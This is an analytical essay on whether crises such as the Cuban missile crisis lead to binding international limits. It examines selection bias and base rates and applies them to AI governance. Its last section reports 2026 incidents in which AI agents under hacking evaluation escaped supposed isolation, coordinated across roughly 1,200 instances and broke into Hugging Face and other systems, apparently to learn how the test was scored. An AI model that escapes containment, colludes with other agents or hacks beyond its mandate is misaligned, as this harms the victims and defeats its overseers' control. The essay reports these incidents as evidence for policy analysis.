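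Choosing different cases leads to somewhat different conditions. Chatham House examined the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19, which it chose because they differed in global impact and in the kind of response. In its list of favourable characteristics, it gives more importance to harm that affects all the major powers equally. It counts the financial crisis as a success, partly because the crisis led to the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. But Basel III is an agreement among regulators, not a treaty, and takes effect through national law. WannaCry led to better cyber defence in Britain but very little international governance. Under the strict definition, none of the three cases produced a binding limit.

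The summary of the same study says that lasting governance regimes are more often "forged in the wake of systemic failure" than created through foresight (Chatham House, 2026). This may be true, but a forecaster needs to know how often failures lead to lasting regimes, and the claim leaves out the failures that didn't. Suppose eight of ten lasting regimes followed a disaster. If there had been eighty comparable disasters, only one in ten would have led to a regime.

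### What followed other nuclear crises

A reader who thinks nuclear confrontations are the right comparison could leave out reactor accidents and epidemics. The table below covers eight such confrontations. A confrontation counts as a success if, within three years, both rivals signed a treaty that limited their weapons or what they could do with them.

| Crisis | What followed within three years | Success? |
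|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1961 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Yes, but Cuba came in between |
| Cuba, 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Yes |
| Soviet–Chinese border clashes, 1969 | Border talks, but no limit | No |
| Middle East war, October 1973 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a protocol on missile defences, July 1974 | Yes |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | No limit; a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles came in December 1987 | No |
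| Kargil, 1999 | No limit | No |
| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | No limit; an agreement to announce missile tests came in 2005 | No |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | The three years end in 2028 | Too early to say |

Able Archer was a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparation for a real attack. The public knew almost nothing about it at the time, so it was at most a warning shot for governments. At Kargil, India fought to remove Pakistani forces from its side of the line dividing Kashmir. In 2001–02 both countries massed troops along their border after an attack on the Indian parliament. In 2025 they exchanged air and missile strikes after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, and India suspended a river-sharing treaty that had survived all their earlier wars.

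Three of the seven completed cases are successes, or 43%. But two of the three, Berlin and Cuba, are credited with the same treaty, the 1963 test ban. Counting Berlin as a success is especially odd because the Soviet Union ended the testing moratorium during that crisis, less than three weeks after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. If we treat Berlin and Cuba as one case, two of six cases are successes. If we leave both out, because we are looking for evidence other than the test ban, one of five is.

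The count also depends on the three-year window and the choice of crises. A five-year window would make Able Archer a success, and a large one, because the 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles. The list leaves out the Indian military exercise Brasstacks, which brought India and Pakistan close to war in early 1987. In December 1988 the two countries signed a binding agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Brasstacks is a less clear success, though, because their leaders had already agreed to this in principle in December 1985.

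### The treaty that followed the 1973 crisis

The one success left in the count shows how little the order of events can prove. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert because it feared that Soviet troops would intervene. Just over eight months later, on 3 July 1974, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In 1962 and 1963, a test ban also followed a superpower confrontation and a nuclear alert within a year.

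People seldom cite the October 1973 war as proof that crises bring treaties, because agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were routine by then. The two governments had signed agreements limiting missile defences and long-range missiles in May 1972, and the 1974 treaty limiting underground tests came out of Nixon and Brezhnev's third summit in three years. They had also signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in June 1973, four months before the war. If the war had started that May, the June agreement would look like an obvious response to it.

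The United States and the Soviet Union signed new limits so often that one followed within three years of any day between February 1964 and the outbreak of the 1973 war, whether or not anything frightening had happened that day. Both signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, a ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed in February 1971, and the missile treaties in May 1972. Less than three years passed between each of these dates and the next, and between the last and July 1974.

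In terms of the running example, *q* was close to 1. If it was 0.95, the chance of a limit after the 1973 crisis was 98.5% under H (*s* = 0.7) and 95.5% under L (*s* = 0.1). The likelihood ratio is then 1.03, so the reader's 22% hardly changes. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is also a weak example of success because it didn't enter into force until 1990, whereas the protocol on missile defences signed the same day did so in 1976.

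### Limits that came without a disaster

A list of shocks can't show how often governments agree to limits without one, as they did in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to ban military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and to let each other inspect their stations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The Option Space cites both as agreements that governments reached before any major disaster, but says such early agreement may be harder for AI because of domestic competition and political polarisation, and because AI is increasingly treated as a security matter.

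These two treaties give a very rough estimate of *q* for Cold War rivals. Two limits were reached without a disaster in the eighteen years from 1950 to 1967, an average of one every nine years. If such limits came at random, the chance of at least one in three years was about 30% (1 − (8/9)³). Starting the count in 1946 would lower that to 25%. Both figures are for a limit on any subject, so the chance of one on a particular subject, such as testing, would be lower.

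With an estimate of *q*, the reader can convert a frequency into a shock effect. If *f* is the share of shocks that a limit followed, rearranging the earlier formula gives:

*s* = (*f* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

For three successes in seven nuclear crises and *q* at 0.3, *s* is 18%, less than half the raw frequency of 43%. For one success in five, *s* is negative, which is impossible for a probability and means only that five cases are too few for this calculation.

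The two treaties also required little sacrifice, because neither superpower had nuclear weapons in Antarctica or in orbit to give up. They are therefore better evidence that governments would agree to early limits on AI uses that none of them has adopted yet than that they would agree to limits on training, in which companies have already invested heavily.

### Partial pooling

These classes are small and have very different frequencies. If we use only the class most similar to an AI disaster, a single case might decide the answer, but if we combine them all, we ignore real differences between epidemics and nuclear crises. Statisticians often compromise with *partial pooling*, which moves each class's frequency towards the overall frequency and moves small classes the furthest. For example, if a hospital has performed one operation and the patient died, it makes more sense to estimate its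 death rate by starting from the rate for all hospitals and adjusting it a little than to put it at 100%.

For a class with *k* successes in *n* cases, a simple version is:

estimate = (*k* + *m* × overall frequency) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *m* is the weight given to the overall frequency, measured in cases. Each class keeps its own frequency if *m* is zero and gets the overall frequency if *m* is very large.

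Fourteen cases are available under the strict definition of a limit: the seven disasters, five nuclear crises (excluding Berlin, Cuba and the 2025 crisis), the financial crisis and WannaCry. A binding limit followed two of the fourteen (14%), the ozone hole and the 1973 war. In the table, *m* is 4.

| Class | Limits / cases | Own frequency | Partly pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 1 / 1 | 100% | 31% |
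| Nuclear crises | 1 / 5 | 20% | 17% |
| Financial crisis and cyberattack | 0 / 2 | 0% | 10% |
| Reactor accidents | 0 / 3 | 0% | 8% |
| Epidemics | 0 / 3 | 0% | 8% |

Pulling each class's success rate toward the overall rate lowers environmental damage, whose only case is the ozone hole, from 100% to 31%. It also raises the classes without a success above zero, which is reasonable, because three failures don't show that something is impossible. The size of these changes depends on *m*, the weight given to the overall rate. With plenty of data, a statistician can estimate *m* from how much the classes differ, but fourteen cases are too few for that, so it makes sense to try several values. As *m* goes from 1 to 20, the estimate for nuclear crises stays between 15% and 19%, while the estimate for environmental damage falls from 57% to 18%, so the nuclear estimate is much more trustworthy.

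The class of AI disasters has no cases yet, so *k* and *n* are zero and the formula gives the overall frequency of 14%. A reader who expects an AI disaster to resemble a reactor accident could use 8%, and one who expects it to resemble a military confrontation could use 17%. Choosing among these figures adjusts for the similarity of whole classes, as the similarity weight does for single cases. All three figures are high as estimates of *s* because they don't account for the chance that the limits were coming anyway.

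### Counting the test ban only once

None of the fourteen cases involves the 1963 treaty, so the reader can still use it as new evidence. If her estimate of *s* is 14% before she considers the test ban, she gives H a probability of 1 in 14, or odds of 1 to 13. If she then takes the test ban at face value, the likelihood ratio is 7, so her odds become 7 to 13 and her estimate of *s* rises to 31%. With *q* at 0.3, the ratio is 2.1 and her estimate rises only to 18%.

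Alternatively, she could add Cuba to the list. Three of the fifteen cases would then be successes, a frequency of 20%. That is less than 31% because the other fourteen cases carry much more weight than her two-hypothesis prior. Either method is legitimate, but using both would count the same treaty twice. If she started from 20% and then multiplied her odds by 7, she would reach 45%, and 14 points of that would come from the double counting.

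Removing Cuba from her list doesn't help if she keeps Berlin as a success, because the overall frequency is then three in fifteen again and her prior still includes the 1963 treaty.

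## Why a famous case gets too much weight

Even a forecaster who counts the test ban only once may give it too much weight, because she already knew the story of the missile crisis, as most people do, rather than picking it from a complete list of international scares. People retell some of these stories far more often than others.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Researchers who look only at successes can't tell what sets successes apart from failures. Geddes (1990) showed this in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, using a theory about economic growth. Scholars trying to explain why some developing countries grew so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over workers and trade unions, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

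Geddes rated labour repression in a much larger set of developing countries on a scale of 1 to 4 and compared the ratings with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, most of which had grown fast, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the full set it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries had grown slightly more slowly. She didn't claim to have disproved the theory, since other factors might have obscured a real effect. But governments in slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often.

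Geddes also examined a theory closer to the argument about shocks. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had traced the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions to a chain of events that began with a military threat from abroad. Skocpol also looked at a few countries that had no revolution, which Geddes considered better than studying only countries that did. Even so, Geddes reports that the conclusions of all three well-known studies she re-examined, including Skocpol's, changed when she tested them on cases chosen without regard to outcome.

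It is the same mistake to start with famous treaties and look back for the crises that preceded them. To see how much difference this makes in the running example, suppose that *q* is 0, so that a treaty comes only if the shock causes it. Suppose also that a crisis becomes famous with probability 0.9 if a treaty followed and 0.2 if none did, and that the reader hears only about famous crises. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 crises under each hypothesis.

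| | Under H (*s* = 0.7) | Under L (*s* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Crises followed by a treaty | 700 | 100 |
| Famous crises among these | 630 | 90 |
| Crises with no treaty | 300 | 900 |
| Famous crises among these | 60 | 180 |
| Share of famous crises that led to a treaty | 630/690 = 91% | 90/270 = 33% |

A famous crisis is therefore 0.91/0.33, or 2.7, times as likely to have led to a treaty under H as under L. For all shocks, famous or not, the ratio was 7. The reader's odds of H become 2.7 to 4, a probability of 41%, and her estimate of *s* rises from 22% to 34% instead of 48%. The evidence is weaker because about a third of famous crises lead to a treaty even under L, where only one shock in ten does.

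The same filter makes a famous failure stronger evidence than a failure picked at random. Under H, 9% of famous crises end without a treaty, compared with 67% under L. A famous failure would lower the reader's estimate from 22% to 12%, while a random one would lower it only to 15%.

The size of the correction depends on how much a treaty raises a crisis's chance of becoming famous. In the next table, a crisis that leads to a treaty still has a 0.9 chance of becoming famous.

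| Chance that a crisis without a treaty becomes famous | Likelihood ratio of a famous success | Her estimate of *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 26% |
| 0 | 1 | 22% |

The missile crisis would surely be famous even without the test ban, because the world came so close to nuclear war. If we ask only whether people would remember it, it belongs near the top of this table. Someone who chose it as the most dangerous moment of the Cold War, and only then looked up what followed, can keep a ratio close to 7. But many people meet the crisis as an example in an argument for AI treaties, and whoever made the argument probably chose it because the test ban followed. A writer who wanted to show that crises don't lead to treaties could have chosen Kargil. A figure near the bottom of the table is more appropriate for a reader who learned of the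 case through such an argument.

The term "warning shot" can introduce the same bias. An event that everybody ignores hasn't made any danger clear to them, so a forecaster may leave it off her list of warning shots. Some critics in online discussions of AI safety therefore object that the label describes how people reacted rather than what happened. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing events based on facts known at the time, such as the number of deaths or the alert level of the armed forces, before she looks at what governments did next.

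### Crises that people survived

Historians can study only crises that people survived, so if the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, nobody would be citing it as a lesson about treaties. Whether this matters depends on what a forecaster wants to estimate.

A warning shot by definition stops short of catastrophe, so *s* applies only to shocks that people survive. If survival is a matter of luck, leaving out crises that end in war doesn't distort *s*. But the risk of war still matters to anyone who hopes for a scare. If a crisis has a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, as Kennedy reportedly estimated, the reader's 48% chance of a treaty falls to 32%, about the same as the chance of war.

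The nuclear crises that ended without war can also mislead us if avoiding war depended on the leaders' caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all nuclear crises involve cautious leaders, who avoid war 90% of the time and then sign a treaty 60% of the time. The other half involve reckless leaders, who avoid war 40% of the time and then sign a treaty 10% of the time. Out of 100 crises, 65 end without war and 29 of those lead to a treaty, which is about 45%. But suppose an AI disaster stays small because the system was too weak to do more harm, whoever was in office. Cautious and reckless leaders would then be equally common after such disasters, and only 35% of the disasters would lead to a treaty. Even with every crisis described correctly, the nuclear record would overstate the chance of a treaty after an AI disaster by about ten percentage points.

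The fact that everyone survived has also changed how people tell the story. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022), an essay on a blog about international relations, argues that a near disaster has become evidence that the nuclear powers are mature and responsible. It adds that the fame of the crisis hides other people who worked for a test ban:

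- Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, proposed a halt to testing in 1954.
- The 29 governments that met at Bandung in Indonesia in 1955 called for a ban on nuclear weapons, including experiments with them.
- Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, supported activists who twice set out for the Sahara to obstruct the first French test.
- In June 1962, four months before the crisis, peace campaigners from around the world met in Accra for an Assembly for a World Without the Bomb.

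The essay still counts the crisis as one of three things that made the treaty possible. The others were worldwide opposition to atmospheric tests and the superpowers' wish to keep other countries from getting the bomb. But anyone who knows only the famous version is likely to put *q* too low. If the short version suggests a *q* of 0 and the longer history suggests 0.3, the difference between an estimate of 48% and one of 31% comes from how people tell the story.

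### One case and many rules

A single case also has too many features to support just one lesson. *Overfitting* means fitting a rule so closely to a few cases that it predicts new ones badly. The three rules below all fit 1963 but make different predictions about AI.

| Rule | Why it fits 1963 | What it predicts for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals accept a limit within a year of a shock that makes both leaders fear for their lives. | Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared nuclear war, and their governments signed a treaty nine months later. | A frightening enough disaster would bring a limit. |
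| Rivals accept a limit when a draft is ready and each can check the other from its own territory. | The draft of August 1962 needed no inspectors. | No disaster would bring a limit on training until someone solves the problem of checking it. |
| The two leading powers accept a limit when it costs them little and puts pressure on a third. | Both could go on testing underground, and both had reasons to put pressure on China. | A limit could come without any disaster, once a third country threatens to catch up. |

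The first rule implies a high *s* for a sufficiently frightening disaster. The second implies that *q* and *s* are both low for now. The third implies that *q* may become high while *s* stays near zero. All three rules give the events of 1963 a high probability, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is about 1, and anyone who prefers the first rule needs a reason other than the test ban.

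The number of rules that fit a single case grows quickly with the number of features considered. Suppose a historian lists ten features of the 1963 case and considers rules of the form "rivals accept a limit when, and only when, these features are all present". The case fits 1,023 such rules, one for each way to choose one or more of the ten features. If she then finds a treaty that came about with only five of the features, all but 31 of the rules fail. A crisis that had five of the features and led to no treaty would eliminate only 31, leaving 992. She therefore learns most about which features matter from treaties that came about in very different circumstances, such as the Antarctic Treaty, which followed no disaster.

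Lists of conditions drawn from a handful of cases deserve the same suspicion. The survey of seven disasters, for example, ends with five conditions that make an agreement more likely. If a coin toss decided whether each disaster had some irrelevant feature, the chance that the feature would be present in every success and absent from every failure would be only 1 in 128. But a researcher who tries a hundred such features has a 54% chance of finding at least one that fits all seven disasters by luck. If she can also combine features, she is almost certain to find a fit.

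The survey's conditions may still be right. It makes sense that governments can draft a treaty faster if a trusted institution already exists, and most people would have believed this without reading about Chernobyl. Such general knowledge is the main support for the list. To test the list, a researcher would have to fix the conditions first and then apply them to disasters that weren't used to write it.

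### Why a vivid case persuades people

Even people with statistical training trust small samples too much. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) told psychologists at professional meetings about an experiment on 20 people that had given a statistically significant result, and asked how likely a further group of 10 was to give a significant result by itself. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 psychologists chose a figure between 40% and 60%. They expected even small samples to look like the population they came from.

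Tversky and Kahneman also describe a researcher who offers infants two toys and finds that four of the first five prefer the same one. If infants had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur three times in eight, yet many psychologists would start to believe in a real preference.

People who trust small samples rarely discover their mistake, because they can find a cause for every surprise. They can do the same with disasters. Chernobyl led to two binding conventions and Fukushima led to none, and it is easy to list differences between the accidents that might explain this. But if both had the same 50% chance of leading to a convention, their outcomes would still differ half the time. Some of the differences in outcome that writers explain may be due to chance.

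Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found a similar pattern when participants had an incentive to answer accurately. People expected short runs of coin tosses to be more evenly balanced than they are, and they underestimated how close large samples come to the true proportion. If people judge history this way, they will give too much weight to one famous case and too little to a large set of cases.

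Political leaders learn from history in much the same way. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that an event influences leaders most if they lived through it early in their careers, if it mattered greatly to their country, and if they know of few others to compare it with. He also thought that people pay more attention to what happened than to why. SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes for a US Air Force school, quotes him as saying, "Different people use the same event to support different policies."

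E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* explains that people often learn superficially from history because they mistake striking features for important ones. It criticises the belief that appeasement always encourages aggression. People usually draw that rule from the Munich agreement of 1938, so the rule is a good example of generalising too much from one famous case.

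Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) is about the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Officials compared Vietnam with the Korean War, with Munich and with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong argued that they used these comparisons to decide what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake and what to do, and to judge whether a policy would work, whether it was right and what might go wrong, not just to justify choices they had already made. The Korean War gave them reason to think that American troops could save South Vietnam, but also that too strong an attack on the North might bring China into the war. In Khong's view, this helps explain why President Johnson escalated gradually.

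The 1963 precedent can serve several of these functions at once. It presents AI as an arms race between two rivals, makes a treaty seem the natural remedy, and suggests that a treaty is likely to follow a scare. The last suggestion is a claim about *s*, and it may seem better supported than it is because the rest of the comparison is persuasive. Avoiding analogies altogether would not be much better, since a person with no past cases has only her theory to rely on. The officials Khong studied had three comparisons available, and with more to choose from they would have found it harder to treat any one as decisive.

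### Which precedents AI strategists cite

Seven recent texts about AI and warning shots offer a way to check whether people who write about AI disasters rely too heavily on the 1963 test ban.

The legal scholar Chesterman makes the most confident claim about crises. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, he writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." He cites the League of Nations and the United Nations, which followed the two world wars; the IAEA, which followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki; and the taboo on chemical weapons, which he links to the gas attacks of the First World War. He contrasts these with climate change, a slow crisis on which governments still find it hard to act even though the science is fairly clear.

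All of his successes are institutions or norms that exist, so he chose them by their outcome. That is the right way to test his own claim, because if major change requires a crisis, every major change should have one behind it. But we can't tell from his claim, or from the similar one from Chatham House, how often a crisis leads to change.

*Will there be warning shots?* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The paper advises against relying on warning shots. It argues that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would probably come from a weaker system. AI companies could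 then respond that the world needs better AI to defend itself. The paper's main historical example is COVID-19. Many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic, but in August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted around the world.

The same text describes a shock that did lead to drastic action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected with them. Some officials had already wanted to do so and used the attacks as an excuse. Similarly, a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in many governments were already prepared to push for one. Like the draft test ban of August 1962, the Iraq example suggests that preparation determines how governments respond to a shock, although it also shows that the response may have little to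 do with what caused the shock.

MIRI has also proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action against superintelligence:

- it is likely enough to happen;
- it comes early enough for governments to respond;
- it makes a strong emotional impression;
- it is sudden, so that people don't gradually get used to it;
- it is unexpected and makes people question what they believed;
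- people blame AI for it, whether or not they are right;
- it turns people against further AI development;
- a workable policy is ready, with people in a good position to promote it.

MIRI applied the first seven to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on essential services. A pandemic that someone created with the help of AI would be shocking and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and governments might respond by using more AI to prevent the next one. Better military AI would probably make governments want more of it. MIRI concludes that there may well be no warning shot that brings an adequate response, and that governments shouldn't wait for one.

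The criteria are sensible, but they come more from reasoning than from a count of cases, and some of the historical lessons behind them rest on little evidence. For example, MIRI compares the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States, with a 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The Colonial Pipeline attack made a much stronger impression, although it did no physical damage. MIRI infers that disruption to everyday life matters more than technical sophistication or physical damage. But the two cases fit equally well with the explanation that Americans pay more attention to attacks on their own country.

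The ozone hole is a test case that MIRI didn't use. It did no visible harm and had developed over years, so it does poorly on at least two of the criteria, strong impression and suddenness. Yet a binding limit, the Montreal Protocol, followed. MIRI could fairly reply that the protocol was probably coming anyway.

A long list of requirements also tends to make success look unlikely. If a disaster had an 80% chance of meeting each of eight independent criteria, it would have only about a 17% chance of meeting all eight. The real criteria aren't independent, since a sudden disaster is more likely to shock people. MIRI also allows that society might respond to an event that isn't sudden. The list is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a hopeful scenario than for calculating a probability.

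The other four texts are the survey of seven disasters and three online essays. In one essay, a campaigner for a pause in AI development argues that a disaster will change minds only if the public already understands the danger. She imagines an AI system killing thousands of hospital patients, and news reports blaming power cuts and faulty software until people lose interest. Her example of a successful warning shot is the release of ChatGPT, which led her to leave her job and found a campaign group. Another essay lists projects that would help people prepare, and the third argues that the AI safety community has neglected such preparation.

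| Text | View of warning shots | Main precedents | Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman | Major change requires a crisis | World wars, Hiroshima, gas attacks, ozone hole, climate change | No |
| *Will there be warning shots?* | Don't rely on them | Apollo 1 fire, air crashes, COVID-19, 11 September | No |
| MIRI's criteria | Don't wait for them | COVID-19, cyberattacks, the war in Ukraine | No |
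| Survey of seven disasters | They work if the conditions are right | Chernobyl, COVID-19 and five others | One sentence and a footnote |
| Campaigner's essay | Educate the public first | ChatGPT | No |
| List of projects | Prepare to use them | COVID-19, ChatGPT, the survey's cases | No |
| Essay on neglected preparation | Prepare to use them | Recent AI incidents | No |

These texts don't show writers giving the 1963 test ban too much weight. Six of them don't discuss the Cuban missile crisis. The survey mentions it in passing, as a near catastrophe that led first to the hotline and the test ban, which prepared the way for later and wider treaties. Other writers on AI use the crisis for different purposes. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* asks what might have happened if an AI system had made launch decisions during that crisis and other Cold War scares.

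The texts give better evidence of reliance on a few vivid cases. Four of the seven mention COVID-19, but none uses the Threshold Test Ban Treaty or the wars between India and Pakistan. Most of the writers who cite the pandemic treat it as a warning that even a terrible shock may change little. If they give it too much weight, they will underestimate how much shocks can change, whereas someone who gives the 1963 test ban too much weight will overestimate it. Citing COVID-19 isn't necessarily overfitting, though, because one failure is enough to refute the claim that a big enough disaster always brings an adequate response. It would be overfitting to conclude from the pandemic that such responses are rare.

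Seven texts are also a small, non-random sample. Speeches, interviews and private conversations may rely on the missile crisis more than written analyses do.

### What a famous case is good for

One argument for relying on famous cases is that they are the best documented. Historians of the test ban know what the Soviet delegate said at a private meeting in August 1962, what Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that December and how many inspections each side would accept. For an obscure crisis, they may know only that it happened and whether a treaty followed. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars often admit to choosing cases for practical reasons such as this.

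This reply works for *q*, because good records can narrow the range of plausible values, so the reader doesn't have to settle for a vague average. Detailed records also let organisations learn from the many decisions inside a single event, as March and his colleagues recommended.

Documents from the missile crisis can correct a mistaken account of what caused the treaty, but they can't show how many other crises led to no treaty. They therefore can't remove the bias that comes from choosing a case because it is famous. Fame also affects which documents are available, because historians put more effort into finding and publishing records of events that people already care about.

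A charge of selection bias can be mistaken. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article by the political scientists David Collier and James Mahoney, warns that debates about selection bias sometimes stall because participants misunderstand the outcome under study. Geddes accepts that a researcher who studies only successes can still explain differences among them. A researcher can therefore learn a good deal about why the test ban was narrow and the Montreal Protocol became broad by comparing those two treaties. She needs to include failures only when she asks how often shocks produce treaties.

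A researcher could use both kinds of evidence by choosing her cases before looking at their outcomes. She might list every time since 1945 that a nuclear power raised its forces' alert level during a confrontation, and record whether the rivals signed a binding limit within three years. From the full list, including the crises few people remember, she could calculate how often a limit followed. She could then use the missile crisis archives to learn how a shock can lead to a treaty.

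## AI incidents so far and a combined estimate

A forecaster can record the AI incidents of 2026 as cases before she knows how they turn out. No treaty has followed them yet, so nobody can have picked them because one did. They also involve AI rather than nuclear weapons. They are still weak evidence, mainly because governments have had little time to respond.

### The incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.) *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.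 They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta and Google disclosed breaches too. These incidents were all far smaller than the disasters the argument from 1963 is about, which would kill many people or shut down a country's essential services.

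In November a series of outages caused much more disruption in the United States, but it isn't clear that they belong on the list. They halted air travel across the country, interrupted Microsoft's email services and briefly disrupted the National Security Agency's network, according to The Straits Times' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes the outages to software patches for weaknesses that AI had found. The top American intelligence official attributed them to separate maintenance and technical changes. Both accounts could be true, since a patch is a technical change. But a common cause is harder to reconcile with Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement, reported in WFTV's *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026), that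 there was "zero" information linking the failures to each other or to a malign actor.

Even if the patches caused the damage, AI had only found the weaknesses, and people had made the repairs. A forecaster should decide in advance how directly an AI system must cause harm for an incident to count, to avoid choosing cases by the public's reaction.

### What companies and governments did next

The table lists the main responses up to early December 2026. None of them is a binding limit.

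| Response | Date | Legal force | Does it limit an activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | August and September | None | Yes, for as long as the company chooses |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | 25 September | Unclear | No |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | None | Only through voluntary controls and audits |
| US–China understanding on military AI | 19 November | None | Yes, if both governments keep to it |
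| US–China "joint guardrails" | 20 November | None so far | Unknown |

The companies acted first. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in late September. Like the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, these pauses were real restraint, but the companies could resume whenever they chose.

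ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese governments' announcements of their incident channel, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the American text refers to "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Like the hotline of 1963, the channel restricts nothing, but it addresses a danger that the OpenAI break-ins exposed. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu adds that the channel's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

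The White House accord is a voluntary agreement between the American government and SpaceXSI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't include any Chinese company. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies later set themselves deadlines of 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their technical controls.

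Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This response comes closest to a limit between rivals, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a human must do.

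The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details about their contents or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. For a forecast, his announcement counts as a promise to negotiate.

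### Measures that were already under way

Governments also took steps unrelated to the break-in. Illinois's governor signed the state's AI law on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August, but EU governments and the European Parliament had set that date in a 2024 law. Someone who looked only at the timing might count both as responses to the break-in.

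The American government had already begun to change its approach too. In the spring it had to respond to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could carry out cyberattacks, and in June an executive order let officials learn more about new models before their release. Chesterman notes that by the middle of the year there were signs that worries about Mythos were changing governments' attitude to firm limits. He describes the international response to AI before then as "overwhelmingly non-binding". According to a United Nations count he cites, only seven countries belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives in 2024, and a hundred belonged to none.

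The new agreements between the United States and China also built on earlier work. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that when the two countries announced the incident channel, they promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, so this work had already started. The understanding on military AI extended a statement from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

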